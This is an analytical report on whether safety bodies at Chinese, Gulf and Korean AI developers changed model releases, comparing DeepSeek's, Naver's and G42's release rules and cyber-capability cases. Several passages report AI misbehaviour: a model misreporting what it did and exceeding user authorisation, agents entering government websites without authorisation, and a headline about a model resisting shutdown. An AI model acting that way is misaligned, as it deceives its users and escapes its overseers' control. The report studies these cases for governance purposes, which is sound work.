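# Public evidence on whether safety bodies at Chinese, Gulf and Korean AI developers altered releases

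## What would show that a safety body changed a release

Companies that train large AI models often assign a group of employees to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. "Safety body" here means any such group, whether it is an ethics committee, a board, a research centre or an ordinary team, and whether or not it can stop a release. Several developers in China, the Gulf and South Korea say that their safety bodies can delay, restrict or block a model. People outside these companies see very little of that process. They see when a model is released, in what form, and with what documents, if any.

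Three claims are easy to confuse when a release looks cautious: that the release changed, that it changed for safety reasons, and that a safety body inside the company changed it. A firm can postpone a model because it is short of chips. Its managers can also hold a model back because they worry about misuse, without ever asking their safety committee.

The question applies to seventeen developers. The Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot AI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), MiniMax and ByteDance. The Gulf developers are G42, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and Humain. The Korean developers are Naver, Samsung, LG, SK Telecom, Kakao and KT.

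### Hosted access and open weights

A developer can release a model through hosted access or as open weights. With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers, and customers use it through a website or an API, which lets other software send it requests. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with enough hardware can download them and run the model.

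A model's host can refuse requests, watch for abuse, ban users and withdraw the model. Releasing the weights openly removes most of that control. As 刘 (2026) points out in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the guardrails that run on the developer's servers are not released with the weights. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* (December 2025) calls it trivial for users to also strip out the refusals trained into the model itself. The developer cannot recall the weights either. Transformer gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator found after release to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. It was eventually pulled but still circulates.

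A safety body has many chances to correct a mistake in a hosted service but only one when the developer releases a model's weights. Any influence it has therefore matters most in the decision to publish those weights.

The pressure on that decision mostly favours publishing. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and within a day it led a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The next day Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source, but also warned about AI in the same speech.

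### Two sets of promises

Outsiders have some right to expect evidence, because many of these firms promised things that ought to produce it.

The first promises date from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised accountable governance and a published safety framework explaining which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set level of risk. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the companies also agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, restated the institute's commitment to open-sourcing its language models in the same announcement.

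Five of the seventeen developers were among the sixteen original signatories: Z.ai, G42, TII, Naver and Samsung Electronics. MiniMax signed later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts four late signatories. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA appear in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* but not among the original sixteen.

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed a domestic text, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Of the seven Chinese developers in this report, all but Moonshot signed. ByteDance signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine, and MiniMax signed as Shanghai Xiyu, while the English translation lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest". Signatories promised to set up a safety team, name a leader responsible for AI safety, have specialists attack their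 models in tests before release, and take "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives".

The two texts share much of their language, but outsiders would need to look for different evidence of compliance with each. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, observes that the Seoul text centres on red lines, which are levels of risk that a released model must not reach, and on what a company does when a model reaches one. The Chinese text has no such focus. A Chinese signatory would therefore breach it by having no safety team, but not by never withholding a model. Singer also notes that the industry alliance works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. This complicates attribution, since a Chinese firm that holds a model back may be responding to its regulator as much as to its own committee.

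The table lists these promises alongside each developer's publicly known safety body, if any. "None known" means only that outsiders can't see one, and a team may well exist.

| Developer | Promises signed | Safety body in public view |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Chinese | AI science and technology ethics committee, disclosed in December 2026 |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | Chinese | Technology ethics committee, set up in 2022 |
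| Tencent (Hunyuan) | Chinese | An AI-safety framework; deciding body not known |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | Neither | None known |
| Z.ai (GLM) | Both | Promised a team and a named leader; deciding body not known |
| MiniMax | Both | Promised a team and a named leader; deciding body not known |
| ByteDance (Doubao) | Chinese | Promised a team and a named leader; deciding body not known |
| G42 (Abu Dhabi technology group) | Seoul | Frontier AI Governance Board |
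| TII (Abu Dhabi research institute, Falcon) | Seoul | None known |
| MBZUAI (Abu Dhabi university, K2) | Neither | None known |
| Humain (Saudi state-backed company) | Neither | None known |
| Naver (HyperCLOVA X) | Seoul | Future AI Center, with a board-level risk committee above it |
| Samsung Electronics | Seoul | A safety framework for on-device AI; deciding body not known |
| LG (EXAONE) | Neither | Ethics staff at LG AI Research, who assess projects for ethical impact |
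| SK Telecom (A.X) | Neither | An internal AI-governance function |
| Kakao (Kanana) | Neither | A technology ethics committee for the Kakao group |
| KT | Neither | Responsible AI Center |

DeepSeek's committee has the clearest public link to a release decision. 刘 reports that it must approve any weight release once a model matches or beats the strongest open-weight models in a risk area. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and from the legal, policy, model, product, operations and safety teams. That mix is sensible for a company, but it makes the third claim harder to establish. If the committee blocks a model, managers and product staff will be among those who blocked it, so it will be hard to distinguish a decision by the safety body from one by the company.

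For Moonshot, Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* (September 2026) mentions a review after researchers got Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons. The article does not identify who ran the review.

### Five forms of altered release

An altered release is one that differs, in any of five ways, from what the developer would otherwise have shipped.

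- Delay: the same model comes out later than planned.
- Withholding: the model, or its weights, does not come out at all.
- Staging: the model comes out in steps, for example as a hosted service first and as downloadable weights some months later.
- Restricted access: only certain customers or countries get the model, or users must pass a check first.
- Reduced capability: the public version can do less than the developer could have shipped, perhaps because staff removed material on a dangerous skill from the training data.

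DeepSeek's options overlap with these. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026), the company may respond to an unacceptable risk by pausing the release, switching to another version of the model or removing dangerous capabilities.

The definition is hard to apply because it depends on what "would otherwise have shipped". Outsiders can identify a delay only if they know the planned release date, and a reduced model only if they know about the fuller version. When a developer announces nothing in advance, outsiders have no baseline, and even a large change looks like an ordinary launch.

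### Five steps of evidence

Evidence about a safety body's influence comes in very different strengths. It helps to sort it into five steps, from weak to strong.

1. A rule exists on paper. The developer has published a policy under which some body can hold a model back. This establishes an intention and perhaps a procedure, but a company can write such a rule and never apply it. 刘 makes the same reservation about self-imposed rules in general, especially where safety and commercial interest collide.

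2. A release changed. There is a baseline (an announced date, a habit of publishing weights, a stronger sibling model) and the actual release departs from it. On its own this is compatible with any cause at all, including late chips, a regulator's request and a decision to charge for what used to be free.

3. The firm gave a safety reason. How much this is worth depends on how specific it is. "We take safety seriously" costs nothing. A statement that a model failed a particular kind of test gives other people something to check, and it embarrasses the company a little, which makes it more believable.

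4. A named body is shown to have decided. Minutes, a signed approval, testimony from a member or an official account of who ruled on what would all do. A spokesperson's "we decided" would not.

5. An outsider confirmed it, or the counterfactual is known. Someone without a stake has seen the record, or there is independent proof of what the company would have released had the body stayed silent.

The second step supports the claim that a release changed, the third that it changed for safety reasons, and the fourth that the safety body brought about the change. The fifth checks all of these. The steps are ordered by strength, not time, and a case can meet a later step without meeting an earlier one. For example, a company might give a safety reason for a change that no outsider can confirm happened.

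Outside tests of a finished model are valuable but mostly do not reach the fifth step. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reported that Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran 34 evaluations of a DeepSeek model through the public API in October 2026, without funding or special access from the company. Such tests can establish how the model behaves, but not whether anybody at DeepSeek wanted to hold it back or what an earlier version looked like.

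A lack of public evidence is also hard to interpret. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, its documentation did not mention any safety testing before deployment, though Transformer acknowledged that the company might have done the tests without disclosing them. A safety body that has never altered a release may be powerless, but it may also have had nothing dangerous to stop, or have secured changes months earlier, during training, where outsiders would not notice. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that, under DeepSeek's new policy, the documents accompanying each model are to include a summary of test results and the reasons for the release decision. If those reasons are specific, outsiders would routinely have third-step evidence.

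### A comparison case: GPT-6.1 Astra

An American case illustrates how good public evidence can get. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. The Wall Street Journal broke the story. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

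Jain said the model failed in two ways. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, meaning that in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done, and it went beyond what users had authorised. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when doing so could be unsafe. The same work had made the model better at finishing tasks, and Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within limits.

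This is much stronger evidence than a general appeal to caution. The release had a planned month, so the change is visible. An official responsible for safety spoke on the record. The evidence also includes descriptions of two regressions, which a company is unlikely to invent because they make it look bad. Shelving the model was also commercially awkward, because OpenAI's developer conference opened the next day and its rival Anthropic launched a new model on the day of the announcement. The claims that the release changed and that safety was a reason for it both look well supported.

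The claim that a safety body changed the release is weaker. Jain explained the decision, but the press accounts do not establish who made it. It could have been Jain's team, a separate advisory group or the chief executive after seeing the test results. Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers, which suggests that safety staff were involved in the decision but does not show that they made it.

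OpenAI's published framework does not settle the question either. The risk categories in the version METR compared in December 2025 covered biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not deception or overstepping a user's permission. Unless OpenAI had revised the framework before it stopped this model, it seems to have applied some other standard, so even a careful reader of the framework could not have predicted the decision.

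The accounts also disagree on what happened to the release. Beaumont calls it a delay. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* calls it a cancellation, but also reports that OpenAI would keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6. If OpenAI releases a retrained version under another name, "delayed" and "withheld" will both be partly right.

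None of these accounts gives test scores or a pass mark, or cites an outside tester who had seen the results. The public learned of the October date and the decision to drop it from the same newspaper report. OpenAI had other reasons to look careful that week. It had just paused training of its most advanced models after its agents entered government websites without authorisation, a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was days away, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without external safety checks. Even if Jain's account is entirely accurate, it doesn't show whether the same test results would have stopped the model without these pressures.

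## Published rules for holding back a model

Of the seventeen developers, only DeepSeek, Naver and G42 have published release rules detailed enough to compare with their behaviour. Naver has published two versions, two years apart, so outsiders can see what it changed.

### How DeepSeek sorts its models

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a twelve-page summary of its risk policy in the transparency centre of its website. The policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

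According to 程, DeepSeek's staff must determine for each risk what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 explains that staff consider the model's tendencies because DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to do so from one that has both the ability and the inclination.

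The third question has different answers for hosted access and open weights, so DeepSeek assesses the two separately. 刘 reports that every model intended for open-weight release must go through the tests without the online service's filters. 程 lists this condition only for models at the middle of three risk levels. Under either account, DeepSeek would be testing its riskier models in roughly the state in which people download them, but neither account mentions tests on a model whose own refusals someone has removed.

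DeepSeek then compares the model with two reference groups, one of open-weight models and one of frontier models, the most capable in the world, which companies mostly offer only as hosted services. The comparison gives the model a level in each risk area:

- L1: the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. Once it passes the ordinary assessment, DeepSeek may host it and publish its weights.
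- L2: the model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the frontier. Staff must analyse how close the remaining risk comes to a red line and apply safeguards strictly, preferring those that still work after release. They must also consider a staged release and get the ethics committee's explicit approval.
- L3: the model matches or beats the frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis finds a safety margin and staff have documented that margin internally.

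A model could therefore be L1 for biology and L3 for cyberattacks.

The levels are relative, so a model's level can drop without the model changing. Suppose that Moonshot's Kimi K3 were the strongest open-weight model at cyberattacks and DeepSeek had built a slightly better one. DeepSeek's model would be L2 and would need the committee's approval. If Moonshot then published an even stronger model and DeepSeek updated its reference group, the same DeepSeek model would drop to L1 and no longer need approval. An outsider who saw a delay followed by a release might wrongly assume that DeepSeek had spent the time making the model safer.

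A reasonable argument for relative levels is that a model adds less danger if a more dangerous one is already free to download. DeepSeek's staff have to record this "marginal contribution" when they estimate a risk. But if several developers reason this way, each release makes the next easier to justify. DeepSeek's staff must also record the cumulative contribution, which could correct for this, but only if they give it some weight when they decide.

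No press account of the policy gives a number for the red lines, which ought to be the fixed part of the system, or for the margin below them. 程 lists measuring that margin among the problems the whole industry has yet to solve. The accounts also don't identify the models in the two reference groups, so an outsider who wanted to work out a model's level would have to guess what to compare it with.

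### Who decides at DeepSeek

The policy names the AI science and technology ethics committee as the decision-maker, but the press accounts do not name any of its members and disagree slightly on its powers. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that both L2 and L3 models need the committee's approval before DeepSeek publishes their weights, while 程 mentions approval only under L2. 刘 agrees with Yicai Global, but the same journalist wrote both articles, so this is not independent support. Yicai Global's version is more plausible, because it would be strange for the committee to rule on the less capable models and not on the most capable ones.

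These accounts do not explain whether the committee votes, whether its members from management can outvote those from the safety team, or whether the chief executive can overrule it, all of which matter for its independence. The committee may invite outside experts when it thinks this necessary. It both implements and oversees the policy, so it would be responsible for noticing if it applied the policy badly.

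### What DeepSeek would have to publish

DeepSeek will publish a model card with every release of a general-purpose AI model. The card must include the promised test summary and reasons for release, the risk areas DeepSeek covered, and the results of any outside tests.

This would be a visible change, because the card that DeepSeek (2026) published for its V4 models in April contains no safety test results, list of risks or reasons for the release. It covers the models' architecture, size, distribution, licence, intended uses and training data. DeepSeek may well have run safety tests. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, relay a 2025 South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had completed an evaluation of frontier risks but had not released the results. Experts they cite think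 Beijing's caution encourages companies to keep such information confidential. If that pressure persists, DeepSeek could meet its new promise with a summary that gives very little detail.

The licence offers a simpler check. DeepSeek released the V4 weights under the MIT License, a short standard licence that does not restrict what people use the material for. Under the new policy, the licence and the terms of acceptable use have to cover each of the harms that DeepSeek has identified. If DeepSeek publishes its next weights under the MIT License alone, anyone who opens the licence file will be able to see the breach. (Whether such terms would stop a malicious user is another matter.)

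DeepSeek has also begun to pay for outside tests. It commissioned Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, to evaluate V4 Pro and, according to Hoje Macau's *Modelo da DeepSeek ultrapassou tentativas de desactivação* (2026), agreed not to review, alter or veto the findings. But DeepSeek had released the version under evaluation in August, and Concordia published its report in late November, too late to affect that release. An outside test can influence a decision about releasing weights only if it happens beforehand. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, notes in its *Security Stress Test* of V4 Pro that once the weights are public, any shared method of bypassing the safeguards keeps working indefinitely.

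All of these outputs are produced only when a model is released. If the committee refused to approve a model, the reasons would go into an internal record, and the press accounts mention no duty to announce the refusal. In April 2026, DeepSeek's *Transparency* page listed only released models, with their dates and documents, so a model that the committee had stopped would not appear there.

### Naver's duty to withhold

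In its first framework, a beta version issued in 2024, Naver committed to testing its most advanced models every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance, and to delaying deployment until it had reduced the risks it found.

This rule was crude but fairly easy for outsiders to check, since anyone could work out when a test was due and ask Naver whether it had taken place. The sixfold trigger was harder to apply because it depended on what Naver measured. It could work for computing power, for example, but not for a test score already at 40%, which cannot rise sixfold.

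NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published on 7 July, contains neither trigger. It omits the earlier written duty to withhold and contains no commitment to delay or withhold anything.

Naver gives three reasons for the new version. First, it is building AI into more of its services, including shopping and search, and a model's risks can differ between services. Second, many services now combine several models, some made by other companies. Third, South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. These are good reasons to examine services as well as models, but they don't explain why Naver would stop promising to hold back a model it considers too risky.

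Under the new system, staff first ask whether a service belongs to a "special domain", meaning an area in which the AI Basic Act treats the use of AI as high-impact. They then judge how strongly the service could affect people's lives and physical safety, their economic interests or their fair treatment. The answers determine what Naver does:

- For a special-domain service with a high impact, Naver conducts an impact assessment before launch and continues to evaluate the service afterwards.
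- For a special-domain service with a low impact, or a general service with a high one, it sets up safety measures suited to the service.
- For a general service with a narrow use and a low impact, it sets up basic measures and deals with problems after launch.

Naver also runs safety evaluations and uses the results to "determine whether the service meets our safety standards", but it does not commit to any action if a service fails. In 2024 the company put in writing that a failing service would not be launched, and perhaps everyone at Naver takes that for granted.

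The new framework also has no rule on open weights. Its focus on services suits a company that, like Naver, relies heavily on adjusting products after launch, but is a poor fit for downloadable models.

### What the AI Safety Center can do

Naver set up its AI Safety Center in March 2026 in the office of its chief corporate responsibility officer. The Future AI Center, which had the central safety role under the 2024 framework, does not appear in version 2.0. There are now three layers:

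- The teams that build and run services apply the framework under the AI Safety Center's guidance.
- The Center and a risk management working group manage the system, train staff and support the teams.
- The board of directors, through its risk management committee, is the "final decision-making body" for AI safety matters.

Naver describes the Center as independent but does not give it the power to stop a launch. If a service team wanted to launch against the Center's advice, the Center would apparently have to persuade the team or take the dispute to the board. The framework does not specify which disputes must go to the board, or whether a launch has to wait while the board decides. A board committee is unlikely to review every new feature, so most launches probably depend on how service teams respond to the Center's guidance.

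This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the Center affected a release. If Naver cancelled a service, they could not tell whether the Center had objected, the team had lost interest or the board had ruled against it. If the Center's early advice made a service safer, outsiders would see only the improved version. Naver says it seeks advice from independent experts on important decisions and regularly publishes progress reports, but it has not promised to publish individual assessments or the resulting decisions.

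### G42's security levels

G42 published its *Frontier AI Safety Framework* in February 2025, after working on it with METR and SaferAI, another organisation that studies how AI companies manage risk. According to its summary page, the framework sets capability thresholds for two dangers: help with developing biological weapons and the automation of cyberattacks. G42 may add autonomous operation and advanced manipulation later. G42 tests for these abilities throughout a model's life, and a model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards.

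The safeguards come in two sets of four levels. The deployment levels are meant to prevent misuse. Level 1 has basic safeguards, and level 2 adds real-time monitoring and filters users' requests. At level 3, G42 has specialists attack the model and releases it in phases. Level 4 is for "high-stakes models". The security levels protect the model's weights from theft. Level 1 provides almost no protection, level 2 has access controls, level 3 has encryption with shared control, and level 4 provides the maximum protection.

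The security levels also limit open release, although G42 does not present them that way. It describes only level 1 as having "potential for open-source release". Level 2 requires access controls, which published weights cannot have, so G42 would break its own framework by publishing the weights of a model that needs level 2 or higher.

That makes the security levels more useful to an outsider than the full framework's power to "limit deployment", which could mean anything from turning away a few customers to cancelling the model. The full framework also provides for an annual external review. G42 mentions neither this power nor the review on its summary page.

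G42's Frontier AI Governance Board oversees safety protocols, compliance and incident response. It is unclear from the summary whether the board must approve each release or only checks that others follow the procedure. G42 planned to set up its governance structures in the first six months, which would be by August 2025 if counted from publication. It also committed to annual transparency reports.

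If the board ruled that a model needed level 2 security, outsiders could not distinguish it from any other hosted product unless G42 explained the ruling. If G42 published a model's weights, outsiders could infer that the company had placed the model at level 1. They could also download it and test whether it gave serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

### The rules compared

| | DeepSeek, 2026 | Naver, 2024 | Naver, 2026 | G42, 2025 |
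|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A planned release, with stricter rules at L2 and L3 | Three months, or a sixfold rise in performance | A service's domain, scope and likely impact | A model reaches a capability threshold |
| What staff test | Abilities, tendencies and safeguards in four risk areas | Risks of the most advanced models | Whether a service works as intended or produces harmful or inaccurate output | Biological and cyber abilities |
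| Who decides | Ethics committee | Future AI Center, with a board committee above it | Service teams, with guidance from the AI Safety Center; the board has the final say | Governance board oversees; its role in each release is unclear |
| What follows | No open weights at L3 without a documented margin | Delay until Naver has reduced the risks | Safety measures, but no stated duty to withhold | Stronger safeguards, and no open weights above security level 1 |
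| What outsiders see | A model card with reasons, if there is a release | Predictable test dates | General progress reports | Annual transparency reports |

DeepSeek's policy is the most specific about open weights and commits the company to providing the most information about individual releases. Naver's 2024 framework most clearly required the company to wait before releasing a model.

### Developers without a comparable rule

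A comparable rule would restrict a model's release based on the result of a risk assessment. As of 4 December 2026, no such rule was publicly known for Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, ByteDance, TII, MBZUAI, Humain, LG, SK Telecom, Kakao or KT. Moonshot has stated a limit on its models' cyber capability, but not a general procedure for deciding on releases. Tencent and Samsung have safety frameworks but no publicly known decision-maker.

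Any of the other twelve may have an internal rule, and the ethics reviewers at LG and Kakao presumably raise objections sometimes. But without a published rule, outsiders cannot tell which objections are supposed to stop a release.

### Whether the rules are only paper

A sceptic could reasonably argue that these documents change nothing. DeepSeek wrote its own policy, will judge its own compliance and calls the policy an internal framework. It disclosed the policy months after V4, so nobody could point to a release as an example of the policy at work. None of the three companies, DeepSeek, Naver and G42, has set out a penalty it would face for breaking its rules. A company can also delete a rule it finds inconvenient, as Naver's second version shows.

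The usual reply is that published rules make later breaches detectable. How far this is true depends on the breach.

Some breaches would be obvious to any reader of the model card, for example if DeepSeek released a model without giving reasons, or under a licence that ignored the harms it had listed.

If DeepSeek instead published the weights of a model that matched the frontier in cyberattacks, outsiders could download it and show that it probably belonged at L3. DeepSeek could dispute the comparison because it has not made its reference groups widely known. Outsiders could not see whether a documented safety margin existed. They could ask, and a company that had promised to give reasons would find it awkward to refuse, but a false answer would be hard to disprove.

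The public would learn of other breaches only through a leak, an investigation or an admission. This would be the case if DeepSeek's managers bypassed the ethics committee, or if a Naver team launched a high-impact service without the required assessment.

Naver's revision also partly supports the reply. Outsiders know that Naver removed the duty to withhold only because it had published that duty. Similarly, they can recognise the missing frameworks of Z.ai, TII and MiniMax as a failure only because those companies signed the Seoul commitments.

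The published rules can help outsiders identify a release that should not have happened, but they are much less useful for identifying one that a safety body prevented. If DeepSeek's committee refused to approve a model that the company had never announced, the policy would have worked as intended, but nobody outside the company would know. All three sets of rules are the weakest kind of evidence on whether safety bodies have altered releases, because they show only that a rule exists.

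DeepSeek's policy could lead to stronger evidence if the company offers its next model as a hosted service but, against its usual practice, does not release the weights. Before December 2026, the natural explanation would have been that it wanted to charge for access. Now there is also a safety explanation, which DeepSeek wrote down in advance.

It would be hard to tell whether DeepSeek withheld a model's weights for safety or commercial reasons, because its most capable model would be both the most likely to reach L3 and the most profitable to sell. Outsiders could look for evidence by testing the model through the hosted service. If it was close to the frontier in cyberattacks but unremarkable at ordinary paid work, the safety explanation would be more plausible. If it was excellent at paid work but clearly at L1 in all four risk areas, the policy would give DeepSeek no reason to withhold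 the weights, and the commercial explanation would be more plausible.

The hosted release should also come with a model card, since DeepSeek promised one for every release of a general-purpose model. If the card named the risk that kept the weights private, outsiders could check DeepSeek's safety reason. If it also reported that the ethics committee had refused to approve the weights, they would have the company's own account of who made the decision.

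## Chinese models released with reduced or restricted capability

Between August and November 2026, before DeepSeek published its policy in December, Z.ai, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba each launched a flagship model and announced safety measures to address its ability to help with cyberattacks. In a Bloomberg report of 16 November, Ding and Anderson presented the four cases as a shift among China's top developers.

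Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba used data filtering, removing material on attacks from training so that their models would learn less about the subject. Z.ai instead trained a model that was much better at attacks than its predecessor, then briefly held back the weights while it ran safety tests.

| Model | Hosted launch | Weights published | Measure announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 14 August | Late August | Safety tests before the weights came out |
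| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 24 October | 5 November, Beijing time | Cyber material removed from training |
| Hy4 (Tencent) | 4 November | 20 November | Cyber training limited to defensive uses |
| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | 16 November | None | Offensive cyber material removed, and extra training against weapons misuse |

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 through its coding products and API. It promised to release the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening safeguards, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. It also reserved the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users, a restriction that cannot apply to downloaded weights.

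The company had reason for caution because, according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" during post-training, the stage in which a developer improves an existing model on chosen tasks. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its gains came from post-training. Its score on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

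According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), Z.ai deliberately added data and training tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but did not intend its skill at exploiting those flaws to grow so much.

The exact length of the wait is uncertain. Ding and Anderson report that the weights came out in August, while noze's *GLM-5.3*, which cites figures read on 18 August, describes the weights as still to come. Together, these accounts put the wait at between four and seventeen days, consistent with the two weeks Z.ai had planned.

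This was a delay only if Z.ai would otherwise have released the weights sooner. Dataconomy reported that Z.ai had also given GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers first, on 13 June, and opened the weights later, so it might have staged GLM-5.3 anyway and used the interval for tests. Z.ai published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while those of the main model were still due. It may have done so because it was worried about the stronger model, but a wish to sell access to the better product for a while would explain it equally well.

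The public explanation was new. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously used safety to justify delaying the release of weights.

Z.ai also reported vulnerabilities to the maintainers of the affected software. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* puts the total at 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. By 18 August, according to noze, Z.ai's register had disclosed 53 of them and kept 2,383 under embargo, which gives maintainers time to fix them before attackers learn the details. The security firm Clouditera had submitted 1,364 of the findings and university laboratories several hundred more, so the total is a poor measure of what GLM-5.3 can do alone.

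These warnings did not alter the model. They may have reduced the harm its open weights could do, although two weeks is very little time to fix more than two thousand flaws.

It is also hard to tell whether the safety review altered GLM-5.3. Z.ai said it had screened risky requests, monitored the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights. The model card gives benchmark scores but no findings from the review. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, judged that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful safeguards.

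GLM-5.3 reaches the third step of evidence, a stated safety reason, because Z.ai gave the reason in advance and tied it to a particular skill. The evidence for the second step, a changed release, is weaker because GLM-5.2 was released in a similar way. Z.ai has not publicly identified a committee or team that made the decision about the weights, so the fourth step is missing. According to DeepLearning.AI, vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. They could provide some outside confirmation by publishing what they found and whether Z.ai acted on it.

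### Kimi K3.1 Pro

While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyber-related text and vulnerability-research tasks from the model's training material, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Some of this material was in the data for mid-training, a stage between a model's broad initial training and its post-training. The rest was in the reinforcement-learning environments, simulated workspaces in which the model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Moonshot kept the general coding material.

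The Indian Express reported that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on xdev-bench-hard, while a similar version without the risk-reduction measures scored 90.5%. The internal benchmark requires a model to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment.

If the two versions had the same training apart from the cyber material, removing that material caused the gap of 9.5 percentage points between their benchmark scores. The released version failed on 19.0% of the benchmark, twice the failure rate of the unfiltered version.

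Moonshot trained an unfiltered version, close to what it would have released without the filter, and published its score. This is the closest to a counterfactual in any of the four cases, but Moonshot may have trained that version only for comparison and never considered releasing it.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the two numbers. Moonshot designed the benchmark and reported the results itself, and no one had independently verified them when it announced them. A "similar" version could also differ in other ways, such as training length. And one version already scores above 90%, which leaves little room for a higher score, so the gap might be wider on harder problems.

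The filtered model was also still better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, by a wide margin on at least one benchmark. K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, according to a table in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Kimi K3 had scored about 32%, both in Z.ai's tests and in the government evaluation described in TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The exact increase is uncertain because different testers produced these scores, but the gap is far too large for differences in testing to explain all of it.

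Z.ai considered GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, risky enough to need two weeks of tests before it opened the weights. Moonshot's deliberately weakened model scored 20 points higher, close to the 78.0% that Z.ai had reported in August for Mythos 5, which Anthropic makes available only to vetted organisations.

K3.1 Pro's starting point may be part of the explanation. IT之家 describes the model as Kimi K3 with a large amount of further reinforcement learning. The filtering could limit what this later training added, but any knowledge of attacks already in K3 would have carried over. General coding skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove, presumably helps with exploits too.

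### Does Moonshot's reason fit its scores?

Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Outsiders can compare this aim with the published results.

Read literally, Moonshot's stated aim covers every model in the world, including those that companies offer only as hosted services. In IT之家's table, GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 91.0%. If filtering lowered K3.1 Pro's score by about ten points on this benchmark too, the unfiltered version would have scored about 85%, still well below the frontier. Moonshot could then have met its aim without filtering.

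Moonshot may have been comparing K3.1 Pro with other Chinese models. Filtering lowered its score on xdev-bench-hard from above the 85.7% scored by DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash to below it. But on ExploitBench, K3.1 Pro still beat GLM-5.3, the only other Chinese model with a score in the table. If Moonshot meant to avoid extending the frontier among downloadable models, the filtering was probably not enough.

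Neither reading fits well. Moonshot may have wanted a margin of safety, or the filtering may have lowered scores far more on ExploitBench than on Moonshot's own test. An unfiltered score on ExploitBench would help settle this, but IT之家's table does not include one. The table also leaves the American models' scores on xdev-bench-hard blank, so outsiders cannot compare the 90.5% version with frontier models on the only test for which they have its score.

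### The K3.1 Pro weights

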